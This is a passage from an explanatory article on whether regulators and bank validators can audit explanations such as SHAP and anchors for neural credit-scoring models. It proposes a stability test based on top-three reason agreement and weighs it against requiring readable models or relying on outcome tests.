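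With 10 features, a region contains about one person in 20,000, and an auditor with two million letters could check it. With 30 features, it contains one in 69 trillion, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. The constants in the proof are small, so for 10 features the theorem rules out only very small samples. For regions as small as those with 30 features, and a permitted error of 1%, it rules out a reliable audit with fewer than about two billion letters.

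Real applicants don't lie on spheres, and many banks use simpler models whose local rules hold for large groups. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors on small tables of data can be audited. SHAP falls outside their framework because its values don't come with a region or a rule. SHAP is still no easier to check from letters, since a SHAP value implies nothing definite about the decision on the next applicant. An explanation that passes the check could still mislead, because a bank might choose the most flattering of several accurate ones.

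#### What more access changes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that an auditor with more access to the model could overcome the problem, but they don't say what kind of access it would take. Being able to choose inputs would help a lot. If the auditor can submit 100 invented applications from one region, the standard error is again about 3 points, no matter how few real applicants are in it. Checking 300 explanations would take 30,000 queries, whether the form had 10 features or 30. The bank would have to state each region, and the invented applications would have to resemble ones that people might submit.

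An auditor with the network's parameters could recompute the gradient exactly, or rerun SHAP with the bank's settings and compare the results with the letters. The auditor could also retrain the network if given the training code and data. Even then, some problems can be intractable, such as finding the smallest set of features that determines a decision.

### A test procedure for validators

A validator inside the bank normally has all this access, at least to networks the bank built itself. The validator can combine the experiments on sampling, baselines, retraining and random weights into a routine test of the bank's explanations.

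The validator starts with a sample of refused applications, say 250, and saves each one's score and top three reasons. Next comes a series of changes, one at a time, with new explanations after each. If Tᵢ is the original set of three reasons for applicant i and Tᵢ′ the new one, the top-three agreement for n applicants is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|T_i \cap T_i'|}{3}.$$

Two lists of three reasons drawn at random from the same ten share 0.9 reasons on average, so 30% agreement is no better than chance.

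Suppose the validator retrains the network with a new random seed, and the new network approves 10 of the 250 applicants. Those 10 count as changed decisions, and the validator compares reasons for the other 240. All three reasons stay the same for 120 people, two for 72, one for 36 and none for 12. The agreement is

$$A = \frac{120\cdot 3 + 72\cdot 2 + 36\cdot 1 + 12\cdot 0}{240\cdot 3} = \frac{540}{720} = 75\%.$$

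That may sound acceptable, but half of the 240 applicants would see at least one different reason. A full set of results, also invented, might look like this:

| Change | Top-three agreement | Average change in score | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draws | 97% | 0 | 0% |
| Inputs moved within measurement error | 90% | 0.003 | 1% |
| Different baseline | 62% | 0 | 0% |
| New training seed | 75% | 0.01 | 4% |
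| Random weights | 35% | – | – |

One test reruns the explanations with new random draws on the same network and forms, so any disagreement is sampling error. If agreement is low, the software needs more samples or more background rows. If agreement stays low after that, the third and fourth reasons are probably almost tied, and the bank should report them as tied. It makes sense to run this test first and then use the same draws in all the others, so that sampling error isn't mistaken for another cause of disagreement.

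The validator changes each input within its likely measurement error, for example by rounding income to the nearest $1,000. For categorical inputs, the validator can compare real applicants whose forms are nearly identical. If the reasons change while the scores hardly move, either the network's sensitivity to its inputs changes sharply near these applicants or the explanation method exaggerates small differences.

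When two versions of a form get different explanations, the validator can check whether the network is irregular or the explanation method is wrong by lowering debts by $5,000 on both versions and running the network. If the effects differ in the way the explanations imply, the explanations are accurate and the network is irregular. If the effects are the same, the method is wrong. If the scores themselves move a lot, the predictions aren't robust, which is a more urgent problem. A bank worried about tampering would also need to search for the worst case.

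Changing the baseline doesn't change the network, so its scores stay the same. Low agreement between the explanations isn't an error, but it means the bank has to choose its baseline in advance and state it with the reasons.

The validator should retrain the network with several new random seeds, discard any networks that trained badly, and compare the explanations from the rest. The Bank of England experiment may not have discarded badly trained networks. If agreement is low, the explanations describe only one particular network, so the bank can't use them as evidence of why people default and has to redo them whenever it retrains.

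Explanations may differ between networks trained with different random seeds because the input features overlap. If the validator groups missed payments from successive months under one heading and agreement between the explanations rises from 75% to 95%, the networks were mostly relying on interchangeable features. If many decisions also change with the seed, the supervisor has reason to worry regardless of the explanations.

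**Random weights.** High agreement means the method fails this test. Agreement of 80% would mean that the reasons come mainly from the form and hardly at all from what the network has learned, and the bank should stop using the method. Agreement slightly above chance is normal for methods that multiply by a feature's value, because unusually large debts will often rank near the top whatever the weights are.

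The validator should choose the pass marks before seeing the results and base them on how the explanations will be used. A developer looking for faults can accept 75%, but a letter with one wrong reason in four is a poor basis for an appeal. The computing time is manageable. Hwang and colleagues' SHAP runs took about 10 seconds per person, so 25 rounds of explanations for 250 people would take roughly 17 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time for retraining.

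### Whether to require simpler models

Supervisors could avoid much of this work by requiring models that people can read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention this as an option for critical activities. The case is strongest for tabular credit data, where readable models often predict about as well as complex ones.

A supervisor can test case by case how much a network adds by asking the bank to train the best readable model it can find on the same data and compare the two. If the network would cut yearly losses on a loan portfolio from $20 million to $19.8 million, the gain may not cover the cost of validating the network. If it would cut them to $15 million, banning the network would be expensive, and borrowers would probably bear some of that cost.

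Another option is to accept the complex model and judge it by its outcomes, which fits the US guidance well. Outcome tests measure what the bank cares about and need no explanation of the model, but defaults are rare and take time to appear. Suppose a network predicts that 2% of a group will default and the true rate is 2.5%, so the bank loses a quarter more than it expected. In a group of 1,000 loans, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, so a gap of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance. The group would need about 3,100 loans for that gap to equal two standard errors.

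A bank never learns whether the people it refused a loan would have repaid, so it can't directly identify wrongful refusals from outcomes. A network that relies on a pattern from good economic times may also pass every test until a recession.

Explanations can help with these blind spots if the validator uses them to decide what to test. Suppose SHAP often ranks the default rate in an applicant's neighbourhood among the top reasons for refusal. For each of the 250 refused applicants, the validator replaces that rate with the average and runs the network again. If the explanations were misleading, only these 250 runs are wasted. If 40 of the applicants are now approved, 16% of the refusals depend on the neighbourhood's default rate. That percentage depends on the replacement value, which the validator can state, but not on the explanation method.

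The weakness of this approach is that nobody tests the features that the explanation leaves out. For a loan form, the validator can avoid this by testing every feature. With 30 features and 250 applicants, changing each feature separately takes 7,500 runs, and changing every pair takes about 109,000, which a small network can do quickly. Explanations are more useful as leads for images, where nobody can test every combination of thousands of pixels. Saliency maps are often unstable for single pixels, so a validator should cover or alter whole regions and see whether the prediction changes.

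The evidence on stability and faithfulness best supports this last use of explanations, as leads to investigate. But a supervisor can't use leads to decide whether to approve a network. For that decision, the supervisor can compare the network with a readable model before any loans are made, then test it against outcomes as the loans mature. If the network is also used to set capital requirements, a stricter capital floor can limit the damage until those results are available.
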